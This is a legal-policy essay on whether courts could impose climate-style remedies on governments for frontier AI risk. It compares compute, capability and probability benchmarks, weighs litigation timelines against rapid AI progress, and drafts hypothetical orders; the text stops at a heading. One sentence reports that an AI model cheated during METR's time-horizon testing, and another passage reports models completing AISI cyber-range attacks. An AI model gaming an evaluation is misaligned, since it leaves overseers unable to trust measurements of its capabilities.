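When Shell and Milieudefensie exchanged their last documents in July, Milieudefensie cited a new French ruling (Duurzaam Ondernemen, *'Shell hanteert afleidingsstrategie in cassatie Klimaatzaak'*). On 25 June 2026, a Paris court ruled that TotalEnergies must account for the emissions its customers cause (Euronews, *Paris court orders TotalEnergies to account for customers' emissions*, 2026; date from Sarliève, *Courts Are Doing Their Part on Climate. But Is Anyone Else?*, 2026). By Milieudefensie's account, the French judges rejected the arguments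 that a company has no influence over such emissions and that an obligation would achieve nothing. Also in June, Setzer and Higham found that no case against a company over its general climate policy had led to an order to change its behaviour, not counting the Shell order that was quashed on appeal.

The Supreme Court has not yet ruled. *Big Oil on Trial* (Donovan, 2026), a blog post by a long-standing critic of Shell, still described the case as pending in October 2026. An Advocate General, an independent adviser to the court, must first publish an opinion. Chambers' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, forecasts the opinion for late 2026 or early 2027 and the judgment for the second or third quarter of 2027. The Supreme Court examines only whether the lower judges applied the law properly and gave adequate reasons, so it need not choose a percentage itself.

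The court's answer will matter beyond climate law. If the judges accept that a range of expert figures is enough to find a legal minimum, claimants in other fields could also rely on disputed estimates. If they uphold the appeal judgment, a Dutch court could find that a defendant has breached a duty to prevent grave harm and still be unable to order a measurable result.

In a second case, Milieudefensie wants Shell to stop opening new oil and gas fields as well as to cut emissions in steps between 2030 and 2050. In *Background of the Shell litigation*, the law firm Loyens & Loeff sees a wider shift from abstract outcomes towards specific conduct. The appeal judgment encourages this shift. The judges thought Shell's planned investments in new fields might conflict with its duty, but they did not have to decide because nobody had asked for an order about them.

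### Training compute

A court looking for a number on AI would probably notice training compute first, because legislators have already written it into law. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer that runs 25,000 chips for 116 days, with each chip doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, performs about 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. California's law on frontier AI, which took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, set the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup>.

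Developers know their compute fairly accurately, and an inspector could check it against records of chips and electricity. A government can also control it, at least for data centres on its own territory. But these thresholds only determine which models get extra scrutiny. Nobody considers them a safe limit, so they differ from the 25 per cent that governments treated as a minimum contribution. The European and American figures differ tenfold without contradicting each other, because each legislature was deciding which developers should have to do the paperwork and testing.

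Training compute is also only loosely related to harm. Developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of training, and they can improve a finished model by letting it compute for longer before it answers. To account for this, the AI Act lets a company argue that its model is harmless despite exceeding the threshold, and lets the European Commission classify a model below the threshold as risky or change the threshold.

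A country could comply with an order to cut its training compute by 25 per cent and still produce a more dangerous model. Suppose its developers trained four models last year with 10<sup>26</sup> operations each, and this year train only one, with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup>. Total compute has fallen by 25 per cent, but the new model is probably more dangerous than any of the four. Carbon dioxide does not pose this problem, because three tonnes warm the planet equally whether they come from one chimney or three.

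A judge could avoid the problem by capping each model instead of the total, but no international body has endorsed a level for such a cap. A judge who set one would also be deciding whether to stop or allow a technology, which is a highly political choice.

### Dangerous capabilities

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer must add safeguards, for instance the point where a model gives someone with basic scientific training real help in making a biological weapon. Capability thresholds are more closely tied to harm than compute thresholds are. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework with such thresholds. The European code of practice of July 2025, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, also requires signatories to define risk levels and decide when a risk is acceptable.

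The thresholds are mostly described in words, though, and the code requires each signatory to set its own levels without supplying common ones. Two companies can therefore set different thresholds and both comply, so the code gives a judge a method but no common benchmark.

Measurement is getting harder as models improve. METR, an American research organisation that tests AI models, estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In May 2026 METR stated in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks. If a court ordered the state to ensure extra safeguards for every model that can handle 40-hour tasks, this test could not reliably distinguish a model that manages 20 hours from one that manages 60. METR can add longer tasks, but somebody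 then has to find out how long people need for them. Task length also measures general competence, which can be used for crime as well as legitimate work.

Developers can also change their own rules. In *Urgenda* the State's own abandoned target counted against it, and claimants in an AI case might hope to use companies' promises in the same way. Anthropic's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards shows the limits of that idea. The company rewrote this policy with effect from 24 February 2026, and Semafor reported that month that it would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's reason was that stopping alone may not make anybody safer, and a government that had never adopted the pledge would have even less to explain.

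A court could best use a capability threshold by attaching a consequence to it, for example by ordering that no model above the threshold may be on sale without a defined safeguard. This could work if a regulator had already set both the threshold and the test for it. Otherwise, the parties' experts would argue over each model, much as they argued over oil and gas in the Shell case.

### The probability of catastrophe

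A judge might consider ordering the state to reduce the probability of catastrophe directly, since that is the harm the claimants would be worried about. Such an order would be perfectly tied to the harm but would fail every other condition.

The best-known figures come from a forecasting tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 and published in 2023. Specialists and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events) estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 3 per cent among the AI specialists and 0.38 per cent among the superforecasters. Months of discussion between the groups did little to narrow the gap.

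Imagine that a court borrowed the 25 per cent of *Urgenda* and ordered the government to cut this risk by a quarter:

| | Starting estimate | After a 25% cut | Reduction in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI specialists | 3% | 2.25% | 0.75 |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.285% | 0.095 |

The target based on the specialists' estimate is about six times the superforecasters' starting estimate. A government could comply on paper by consulting the superforecasters instead, which would lower the official estimate by 87 per cent without any new rules. The cut the court wants is also much smaller than the 2.62-percentage-point gap between the two groups' starting estimates.

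A court could not settle the matter from experience either. Among 10,000 worlds with a 3 per cent risk, about 300 would suffer the catastrophe, compared with about 225 at the reduced risk. By the usual statistical standards, a researcher would have to observe about 7,000 worlds with the new policy and 7,000 without it to be reasonably sure of detecting the difference. The court can observe only one world, and it could not continue the case after a catastrophe.

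A fixed panel could answer the same question before and after the government acts. This would make the order checkable, but it would measure opinion, which changes with the news and with the wording of the question. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that AI Impacts published in January 2024, the median chance of AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power was 5 per cent. Participants who were asked about the same outcome through a failure to control AI gave 10 per cent. One particular cause cannot be more likely than all causes together, so part of the difference must come from how people respond to questions. The effect of one phrase was thus larger than the 25 per cent cut that the court would be trying to detect. Panel members might also answer differently because they would know that their answers decided whether the government had obeyed.

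The International AI Safety Report 2026, which Yoshua Bengio chaired and more than a hundred experts helped to write, is the closest equivalent AI has to the IPCC's reports. It describes wide disagreement among experts about how likely people are to lose control of AI systems, but gives no range whose lower end a judge could adopt.

A probability can still be a legal standard. Dutch law, for instance, limits the risk of death from hazardous industrial sites to one in a million a year for people who live nearby. That works because engineers have long records of leaking tanks and burst pipes, and the state prescribes the calculation method. Experts may not believe the result is exactly right, but they all get roughly the same one. There is no comparable record of AI catastrophes, and no agreed method for estimating their probability without one.

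### The share of models tested before release

The last, modest candidate is a court order that a certain share of frontier models undergo independent evaluation before release. Anybody can count the models and the evaluations, and a state can make testing a condition of selling a model within its borders. If developers released ten models last year and outsiders tested six before release, the figure is 60 per cent.

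A court would have no good reason to set the share of models that must be tested below 100 percent. It does not matter which tonne of carbon dioxide a country avoids, but the untested models might include the only dangerous one. The number therefore becomes a rule that developers must have every model tested. Such a rule may be sensible, but ordering it would come close to ordering the state to legislate, because the rule would have specific content and would bind companies that were not parties to the case.

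Counting evaluations is also easier than judging their quality. An evaluator with two days of access to a model would add as much to the total as one with three months. The European code of practice expects signatories to use independent evaluators for the riskiest models, but it allows exceptions, such as when a company searches and cannot find a suitable one. Evaluations can find dangers but do not remove them, so a government could reach 100 per cent coverage while developers released models that had failed. Testing before release also does not address the risks from models that developers already use internally.

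The four candidates and greenhouse gases compare as follows:

| Quantity | Can somebody measure it? | Is there an agreed level? | Does it follow the harm? | Can the state control it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tonnes of greenhouse gas | Yes, within a few per cent | Yes, a range that governments endorsed | Closely | Mostly |
| Training compute | Yes, with access to company records | Only for when scrutiny begins | Loosely | Yes, on its own territory |
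| Dangerous capabilities | Partly, and less well for the strongest models | No, companies set their own | Fairly closely | Through rules for developers |
| Probability of catastrophe | No | No, estimates differ about eightfold | Completely | Nobody could tell |
| Share of models tested | Yes | No, and only 100% makes sense | Loosely | Yes, for models on its market |

Training compute and the share of models tested are easy to count, but a judge could learn little from them about the danger. The probability of catastrophe describes the danger directly but is hard to measure. Capability thresholds are in between in both respects, and they are the most likely to improve, because better tests and common definitions would make them easier to measure and agree on.

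### How a benchmark could still form

The climate range did not exist at first either. The climate convention dates from 1992, the range of 25 to 40 per cent dates from 2007, and the first judgment to rely on the range came in 2015. Governments turned a line in a scientific report into a legal benchmark by repeating it, though they never agreed that it bound them.

Something similar has begun for AI. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to define the thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Twenty-seven countries and the European Union agreed to work together on such thresholds but did not name any, and the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, did not produce any either. A Dutch court could use such texts even though they are not binding, but so far they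 contain no threshold for it to apply.

Suppose, though, that governments declared at several summits in a row that nobody should release a model that gives amateurs substantial help with biological weapons unless an outside body has confirmed its safeguards. Suppose also that the national testing institutes agreed on how to check for this. A judge would then have a standard that comes from outside the court, that the state has accepted, and that an expert can apply to a given model. The standard would contain no percentage, but neither do the legal limits for many poisons in drinking water, which the water simply has to meet.

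Technical standards may produce a number before diplomacy does. The AI Act provides for European standards on general-purpose models, and the code of practice serves in their place until they exist. California's law requires a state agency to review its definitions every year and recommend changes. The judges in the Shell case worried about a frequently revised standard and thought a fixed percentage was incompatible with figures that kept changing. A court could deal with this by ordering the state to enforce the current version, as judges already do with building codes.

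The strongest objection is that experts may not settle on a number because they disagree about the danger itself. Climate scientists who argued over Shell's share agreed that burning less oil was right. Some AI researchers think the gravest risks are decades away or imaginary, and would call a strict threshold a mistake rather than a cautious minimum. Experts are therefore more likely to agree on a few concrete dangers, such as help with biological weapons or attacks on computer networks, than on catastrophe in general.

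A state could also set the number itself if its parliament wrote a threshold and a required safeguard into a statute. Judges would then not need international agreement. They could compare the government's conduct with the statute, as the French Council of State did with the 40 per cent climate target. But claimants would depend on a benchmark that parliament could change whenever it became inconvenient.

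## The length of lawsuits and the pace of AI

Even if a court found a usable benchmark for frontier AI, it would still need years to reach a ruling. The length of the climate cases gives an idea of how many.

### How long the climate cases took

The times in brackets run from the filing of the lawsuit.

| Case | Filed | First judgment | Final judgment | Date for compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
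| Urgenda | November 2013 | June 2015 (1 year 7 months) | December 2019 (6 years 1 month) | End of 2020 (7 years 1 month) |
| Klimaatzaak | 2015 | June 2021 (about 6 years) | Pending after about 11 years | 2030 (about 15 years) |
| Irish climate plan | Autumn 2017 | September 2019 (about 1 year 11 months) | July 2020 (about 2 years 9 months) | None, as the annulment took effect at once |
| Neubauer | November 2018 | March 2021 (2 years 4 months) | The same judgment | End of 2022 (4 years 1 month) |

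Some of the lawsuits' starting dates are debatable. Klimaatzaak sent the Belgian governments a formal notice on 1 December 2014, but Gelders (2025), in *VZW Klimaatzaak v Kingdom of Belgium*, dates the lawsuit to 2015. In Germany, three of the four complaints were filed only in 2020, according to the University of Victoria's *German Klimaklage (Neubauer, et al. v. Germany)*, so most of the complainants waited little more than a year for a ruling.

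The number of courts explains much of the difference. The German case went straight to the only court that could decide it, and the Irish charity skipped the Court of Appeal. In Belgium, the judges ruled within three months of the last hearing in both 2021 and 2023. Most of the time went on the dispute about language and on written arguments, which the parties exchanged for over a year before the first trial. University College Cork's *VZW Klimaatzaak v. Kingdom of Belgium & Others* records another sixteen months of written arguments on appeal.

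Klimaatzaak first asked for a 40 per cent cut by 2020, but that year ended before any judge ruled, and by then the association had replaced the demand with targets for 2025 and 2030. The scientific evidence also changed during *Urgenda*. By the 2018 appeal, according to the University of Victoria's *Urgenda Foundation v. State of the Netherlands*, the judges accepted that the safe limit was 1.5°C of warming instead of 2°C. This did not weaken the order, because a stricter limit made 25 per cent look like a more cautious minimum.

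### How far AI moved in the same time

METR (2026) estimated that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had a 50% chance of completing a software task that takes a skilled person 3.5 minutes. METR later corrected its figures for newer models, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reproduces them. These are 5.9 hours for GPT-5.2 (December 2025) and about 17.4 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), though METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable. The figure rose about a hundredfold in the 33 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and the Irish case also lasted 33 months.

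The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can break into simulated company networks. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended one. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on a much harder network, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR had assessed in June, failed every attempt, while two newer OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run. AISI published this on 1 December, eight months after the April result. The Belgian parties spent twice that long on written arguments for the appeal.

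According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the test was easier for the models because AISI had switched off their safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a badly configured router gave them a better starting position than the institute had intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. By that standard, expert reports that claimants filed with a court in 2025 would probably be out of date before the first hearing.

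The hundredfold rise should be discounted somewhat. Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that errors in the human completion times could shift every model's result by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that they barely changed the doubling time.

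Models also progress more slowly on real work than on benchmarks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates from company data that models reach 80 per cent success only on research tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 to 46 per cent between March and October 2026. Those seven months are a quarter of the time taken by *Neubauer*, the fastest of the four cases.

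### A threshold that ages

Suppose claimants had sued a government in March 2023 and asked the court for an order with a fixed threshold. The order would bar companies from releasing any model that can do one-hour software tasks with a 50% success rate, unless an independent body has approved its safeguards. Suppose also that the case had moved as fast as the Irish one.

| Stage | Date | Leading model | Task length | Compared with the threshold |
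|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filing | March 2023 | GPT-4 | 3.5 minutes | 17 times shorter |
| First judgment | February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | Equal |
| Final judgment | December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 6 times longer |
| Four months later | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 17.4 hours | 17 times longer |

When the case is filed, no model exceeds the one-hour threshold, so the government can call the case hypothetical. By the first judgment, only the newest models exceed it. By the final judgment, every leading company has a model above the threshold, as presumably are many cheaper models that nobody considers especially dangerous, and the approval body has to spread its staff over all of them. If the claimants had asked for an outright ban above one hour, the judges would be deciding whether to take products in daily use off the market.

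To choose a higher threshold, the claimants would have had to predict the next three years of AI progress, and specialists find it hard to predict even one year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, recalls forecasting in January that the longest task length would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would stay below about 15. The early Mythos Preview passed 15 hours in April.

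A case as long as *Urgenda* would end in April 2029. If the length of tasks that leading models can handle keeps doubling every 129 days, as METR has measured since 2023, those models will by then handle tasks that take a person three working years. If it doubles every 196 days, the rate METR found for the period since 2019, they will handle tasks of about five months. A fixed number written today could not suit both outcomes.

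Claimants can usually update their demands during a case, as Klimaatzaak did. This no longer works at the last stage, because a supreme court that examines only questions of law relies on the facts that lower judges established. The Belgian appeal judgment dates from November 2023, when METR's figure for the newest GPT-4 was 3.6 minutes, and the Court of Cassation has been considering the case since April 2024.

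### Enforcing a judgment during the appeal

An appeal normally suspends a Dutch civil judgment, but a court can declare its judgment provisionally enforceable, so the loser must comply while appealing. The Hague District Court did this for Urgenda in June 2015. Otherwise the State could have waited to comply until the higher courts had ruled, which took another four and a half years.

The judge weighs the winner's interest in enforcement against the loser's interest in keeping things as they are. If the loser asks the appeal court to pause enforcement, that court generally assumes the judgment is right unless it contains an obvious mistake. Neither step requires the harm to be imminent, so an order can be enforced during an appeal even when it addresses a diffuse future danger. In November 2026 the appeal judges in the Bonaire case refused to suspend most of the order, even though much of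 the harm to the island is decades away.

Whether an order's effects can be undone is likely to matter more with frontier AI. An order to publish safety tests does little damage if a higher court later quashes it, but a company that had to keep a model off the market for three years would never recover the lost sales. Dutch claimants may also have to pay for damage they cause by enforcing a judgment that is later overturned. Provisional enforcement saves no time before the first judgment, which took six years in Belgium.

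### Emergency orders

Courts can issue emergency orders before they decide a case, but usually only if the harm is likely to occur before they can give a normal judgment. The duty to protect in *Urgenda* extended to harm decades ahead. Claimants can therefore win on the duty to protect and still have no chance of an emergency order.

Dutch summary proceedings (*kort geding*) are the most flexible. The claimant must show that it cannot reasonably wait for full proceedings, and the judge may refuse a case that is too complicated to decide quickly. In February 2021 a judge in The Hague ordered the State to lift its coronavirus curfew at once. The appeal court suspended the order the same evening and overturned it ten days later. In December 2020 Greenpeace lost summary proceedings seeking climate conditions on the state rescue of the airline KLM, because the judge found that the State had no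 legal duty to impose them. A general claim that AI policy is too weak would probably also fail, because it would depend on disputed expert evidence that a judge cannot examine in two weeks.

Section 32 of the Federal Constitutional Court Act allows the German court to issue an interim order if one is urgently needed to avert severe disadvantages or for another important reason of the common good. Unless the complaint is inadmissible or clearly unfounded, the judges ignore its chances of success. They weigh the consequences of refusing the order if the complaint later succeeds against the consequences of granting it if the complaint fails. They are especially reluctant to suspend a statute, and they generally avoid granting in advance what the complainants want from the final judgment.

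In July 2023 the Court stopped the Bundestag from voting that week on a heating law, after a member complained that he had too little time to study it. The harm in that case was tied to a scheduled vote. Complainants who fear a diffuse AI danger would have to show what severe damage is likely in the two years or so before a judgment, while the harm from halting an industry would be certain. A request for new safety rules would also ask the Court to grant in advance what its final judgment is meant to decide. Their chances of getting an interim order look slim.

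The European Court of Human Rights can order interim measures under Rule 39 if there is an imminent risk of irreparable harm to a Convention right. It typically uses them, often within days, to stop a state from deporting somebody to a country where they face torture. A general danger to a whole population would almost certainly not qualify. The Court gave *KlimaSeniorinnen* priority instead, and the case still took three years and four months in Strasbourg.

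All three procedures become more promising when the danger would begin on a known date and the harm would be irreversible. The clearest example would be a company's plan to publish a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, after a public testing body had found that the model could carry out serious attacks. Nobody can recall published weights. But a court could order the government to stop the release only if a law gave the government that power.

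### A duty to keep the law up to date

German constitutional law has a slower answer, which makes parliament responsible for revising its statutes. A statute can be constitutional when parliament passes it and become unconstitutional as knowledge changes. In its 1978 ruling on the Kalkar nuclear reactor, the Constitutional Court said that parliament may have to reconsider a decision if unforeseen developments undermine its basis. In a 1981 case about aircraft noise, the court rejected the complaint and held that parliament breaches this duty only if the old rules have evidently become untenable and it has either done nothing or taken plainly mistaken measures. The 1993 abortion judgment also required parliament to collect reliable data on how its protective rules worked. *Neubauer* added a permanent obligation to adapt environmental law to the latest science.

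This doctrine would help claimants in an AI case, because they could accept that a law was reasonable in 2025 and show that parliament had ignored later evidence, such as the AISI results. Enforcing the duty still requires a new complaint, which would take another two years or more. A court that wants a law to keep up with AI would do better to write the review into its order.

Under the Strasbourg checklist, states should also update their climate targets. The Irish Act of 2015 required a new plan every five years, which is far too long an interval for AI. The following table shows how much task length would grow between two reviews if METR's trends continue.

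| Time between reviews | Doubling every 129 days | Doubling every 196 days |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 2.7 times | 1.9 times |
| One year | 7 times | 3.6 times |
| Five years | 18,000 times | 640 times |

The five-year figures are only extrapolations, since no trend is sure to last that long, but they show that a threshold reviewed every five years is in practice fixed. A review every three months, however, would often have no new test to rely on. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI needed five months to design, build and secure its hardest network, and that the models solved it the first time the institute used it.

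An order could therefore require a yearly review, and an extra one whenever a model passes a test that all earlier models had failed. The regulator would have to use the testing institute's latest results and publish its reasons, even if it changed nothing. Judges are used to checking whether an authority has taken such steps. Governments may use reviews to loosen the rules, as campaigners in South Korea fear will happen with the country's new climate law, so the order could require fuller reasons for weakening a threshold than for tightening it.

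### The case for slow courts

Slow lawsuits may be an advantage while the evidence is still changing. A judge who had ruled within weeks in 2023 would have set a number that was useless by 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated, and its measured task length was 11, 71 or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the cheating.

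AI progress is also uneven. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Someone who expects AI to remain poor at this kind of judgment can reasonably want the courts to wait. The German judges in *Neubauer* partly took this view of climate science, giving parliament considerable leeway because the forecasts were uncertain.

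The strength of this argument depends on how much harm waiting would do. The National Cyber Security Centre expects openly available models to match GPT-6 Astra's attack skills during 2027, because they trail the leading ones by four to six months. If a court waited two years for better evidence about such a model, anybody could already download one with similar skills by the time it ruled. The argument is strongest against orders that fix a threshold, and much weaker against an order that the government test new models and publish the results. Such an order would do little harm if the danger proved smaller than feared, and it would produce the evidence that the judges lack.

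## Each remedy applied to an imagined AI case

In the imagined case, companies in a European state offer frontier AI models to the public. Experts have warned the government for years that such models could help untrained people make biological weapons or attack hospitals and power grids, and the government has done little. A court has ruled that the state violated the right to life under Article 2 of the European Convention. The orders the court can make depend largely on the state's existing laws, so the case has three versions.

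- In version A, a statute obliges the government to publish a plan for protecting people against catastrophic AI risk.
- In version B, a statute imposes safety duties on developers but leaves serious gaps.
- In version C, the state has no statute on frontier AI.

### Version A: a plan that the law requires

South Korea and Japan already require their governments to make AI plans. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires the science minister to draw up a plan every three years, according to the law firm Shin & Kim. Article 18 of Japan's AI Promotion Act requires the cabinet to decide on a plan and the prime minister to publish it without delay (Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025)).

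Both statutes are mainly about industry. The purpose of the South Korean plan is to promote AI technology and national competitiveness, according to *The Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence of the Republic of Korea* (2025), a summary published in Vietnam by the Ministry of Justice Electronic Portal. AI safety is part of one of the seven subjects the plan must cover. The Japanese plan must contain the basic policy for promoting AI research and use, the measures for carrying it out, and anything else the government needs to advance them.

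The Irish judges could quash a climate plan because the statute required it to "specify the manner" of reaching a goal. A Japanese AI plan that never mentioned catastrophes would probably satisfy Article 18. A claimant's best argument would be that the plan must follow the Act's basic principles, one of which recognises that misuse of AI can harm citizens and calls for transparency and other necessary measures. A South Korean plan that left out safety altogether would breach South Korea's Act, but the Act's list of required subjects does not settle how detailed the plan must be.

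The plans are unevenly detailed, the same problem that troubled the Irish court. The National AI Strategy Committee's *Korea AI Action Plan* (2026) is the statutory plan for 2026 to 2028 and has 326 recommendations, 266 of them due by the end of 2026. Four of the recommendations show how the level of detail varies.

| Subject | What ministries should do | Deadline in the main text |
|---|---|---|
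| Computing power | Acquire at least 50,000 advanced AI chips | End of 2028 |
| National superintelligence institute | Found it | End of 2026 |
| Safety of AI in the public sector | Set up attack tests with private security firms and hackers | Mid-2027 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from AI | Develop relevant technology and strengthen international cooperation | None |

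The last entry closely resembles the Irish promises to do more research and "continue to improve". Japan's government replaced its first plan after less than seven months, far sooner than the five years Irish law allowed. *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), from the Cabinet Office, commits ministries to strengthening the national AI Safety Institute and evaluating frontier models for threats to national security. Its governance section assigns each measure to named ministries but sets no deadlines or measurable targets.

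In version A the statute is stricter than either of these, because it requires a plan about catastrophic risk in particular. The court could then quash a vague plan:

> The court quashes the 2027 AI risk plan because it does not cover what the government will do if a model substantially helps untrained people make a biological weapon. The minister must adopt a new plan within six months, and the old plan stays in force until then.

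To comply, the government would have to name the test it will use, the body that runs it, the official who decides how to respond to the result, and the legal power that official will rely on. If no such power exists, writing the plan will make that clear, and voters or members of parliament can ask why.

The order could fail because the new plan is detailed but useless. German judges could assess whether the climate programme was sufficient because emissions cuts have a common unit, so officials can add up the tonnes saved by heat pumps and wind farms and compare the total with a target. AI measures such as testing requirements and incident hotlines have no common unit, so a judge can check that an AI plan is specific, but not that its measures are sufficient.

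Secrecy is a further obstacle. In South Korea, the National Intelligence Service leads the work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and answers to parliament under its own reporting rules. A government could reasonably refuse to publish which pathogens worry it most. The Irish court required detail so that ordinary readers could judge the plan, which they couldn't do without this information. A court might accept a confidential annex for a parliamentary committee, but the claimants could not check it.

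### Version B: duties for developers, with gaps

The EU's AI Act, California's frontier AI law and New York's RAISE Act mostly impose duties on companies. In California, for instance, the largest developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. American constitutional law generally does not oblige the state to protect people from private harm, so a suit like the imagined one would be unlikely to succeed in the US. But a European parliament could copy the American statutes, including their gaps.

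California's law leaves each developer to write its own framework, and no official has to approve a model before its release. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. South Korea's law also imposes duties on companies, and its strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, defined by field of use. The *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, as translated in 2025 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists ten fields, such as drinking water, medical devices and loan assessments, and lets the government add others by decree. A general chatbot that explains how to grow a pathogen falls under none of the ten fields. A separate article covers the safety of models trained above a compute threshold.

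An Irish-style annulment would have little to act on where the law places duties on companies, because there is no government plan to annul. California does require a yearly review of its definitions and a summary of the incidents that companies report, and New York requires a new office to publish an annual report. A court could order an agency to produce a late report or redo a defective one, but a better report would not fix a weak law.

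The closest equivalent to the Irish climate plan is the framework that a developer must publish under California law. A judge could ask whether a reader can tell from it what the company will do, as the Irish judges asked of the government's plan. But only California's attorney general can sue for a breach, so claimants under an imagined European version of the law would need it to let associations sue too.

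A direct challenge to the EU's own rules would be harder still. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that families could not bring a case for stricter EU climate targets, because the rules did not affect them individually in the way EU law requires. A case brought by people who fear an AI catastrophe would probably fail for the same reason, since the catastrophe would affect everyone.

Version B suits a declaration of incompatibility much better. Like the German climate act, the statute protects people to some extent, so annulling it would leave them worse off.

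> The Frontier AI Act is incompatible with the right to life insofar as it contains no rules for models that developers use internally, and gives no authority the power to stop a dangerous release. The Act stays in force, and parliament must close these gaps by 31 December 2028.

Parliament would comply by adding both elements and would decide the details itself, such as whether a ministry or an independent regulator can stop a release. It could also comply by creating a power that nobody uses. South Korea offers a mild example of a law that took effect with little enforcement. Digital Today reported at the time that the government planned at least a year without administrative fines and said it would investigate companies only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or human rights violations. That may be a sensible way to introduce a new law, but if a court had ordered parliament to legislate,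 its case would be over once the law was in place, even if enforcement was weak.

An AI case in an EU member state would face a difficulty that the climate cases did not. EU environmental law rests on a treaty article that lets member states adopt stricter protection than the EU requires, so the German parliament was free to set a tougher target than the EU's. The AI Act rests mainly on the EU's power to harmonise the internal market. Its preamble rules out national restrictions on the development, marketing and use of AI systems unless the Act authorises them, and the Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models. A member state's parliament might therefore tell the court that it has no power to close the gaps.

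The answer is only partly convincing, because the AI Act leaves national security to the member states and does not prevent them from defending their hospitals and networks. A national judge could also ask the Court of Justice whether the EU rules are valid or how much room they leave member states. Still, the remedy would work most simply in a country outside the EU, such as Switzerland or the United Kingdom, if that country had a frontier AI law.

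### Version C: no statute at all

The United Kingdom is in the position of version C. It has no statute on frontier AI, and its AI Security Institute relies on developers to volunteer their models for testing.

British law makes an order especially difficult. The Human Rights Act 1998 forbids public authorities to violate Convention rights, but section 6 excludes a failure to propose legislation to Parliament. A claimant could argue that ministers had neglected existing powers, for example over public health or the security of government networks, but could not win by showing that Parliament should have passed a law on AI. British judges can also make a declaration of incompatibility, but this requires an existing statute that conflicts with the Convention, and it is weaker than the German remedy because it sets no deadline.

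A finding of breach is therefore more likely to come from Strasbourg. The strongest precedent is older than the climate cases. In 1993 a methane explosion at a rubbish dump in Istanbul killed 39 people, two years after experts had warned the authorities of the danger. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004) the European Court of Human Rights held that the right to life obliges a state to regulate dangerous activities, including how it licenses and supervises them. The court awarded compensation, which is of little use to people who want to prevent a disaster. But a judgment before any harm could combine the same duty with a checklist like the one in *KlimaSeniorinnen*:

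> The state has violated Article 2 because it has no framework that can protect people against catastrophic misuse or failure of frontier AI. An adequate framework would at least identify the dangers, define when a model needs extra safeguards, assign somebody to check them, and provide for regular revision.

The definition replaces the carbon budget, and the state would choose the threshold. A government could comply by passing a statute or, less securely, by coordinating powers it already has. It could also list existing guidelines, testing agreements and cyber security advice and call them a framework, much as Switzerland argued that its climate laws already satisfied the judgment. The declaration's effect would then depend on how closely the Committee of Ministers examined the government's response.

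Quashing would be of almost no use in version C. A British government may publish a policy paper on AI, but if a judge annulled it, ministers could withdraw it without replacing it. In France, claimants could challenge the government's refusal to act, as in *Grande-Synthe*. But the legal obligation in that case came from a national target, and in version C the claimants would have only Article 2.

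The best-known European human rights rulings on AI and algorithms concern the state's own systems. In February 2020 The Hague District Court held that the law behind SyRI, a Dutch system that combined personal data to flag possible benefit and tax fraud, violated the right to private life and had no binding effect. Six months later the English Court of Appeal declared that a Welsh police force had used live facial recognition unlawfully. The remedy was straightforward in both cases because a state that must stop using a system knows what to do. The state's task is less clear when a claimant needs it to start protecting them from somebody else's model.

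### Ordering a result, and checking it

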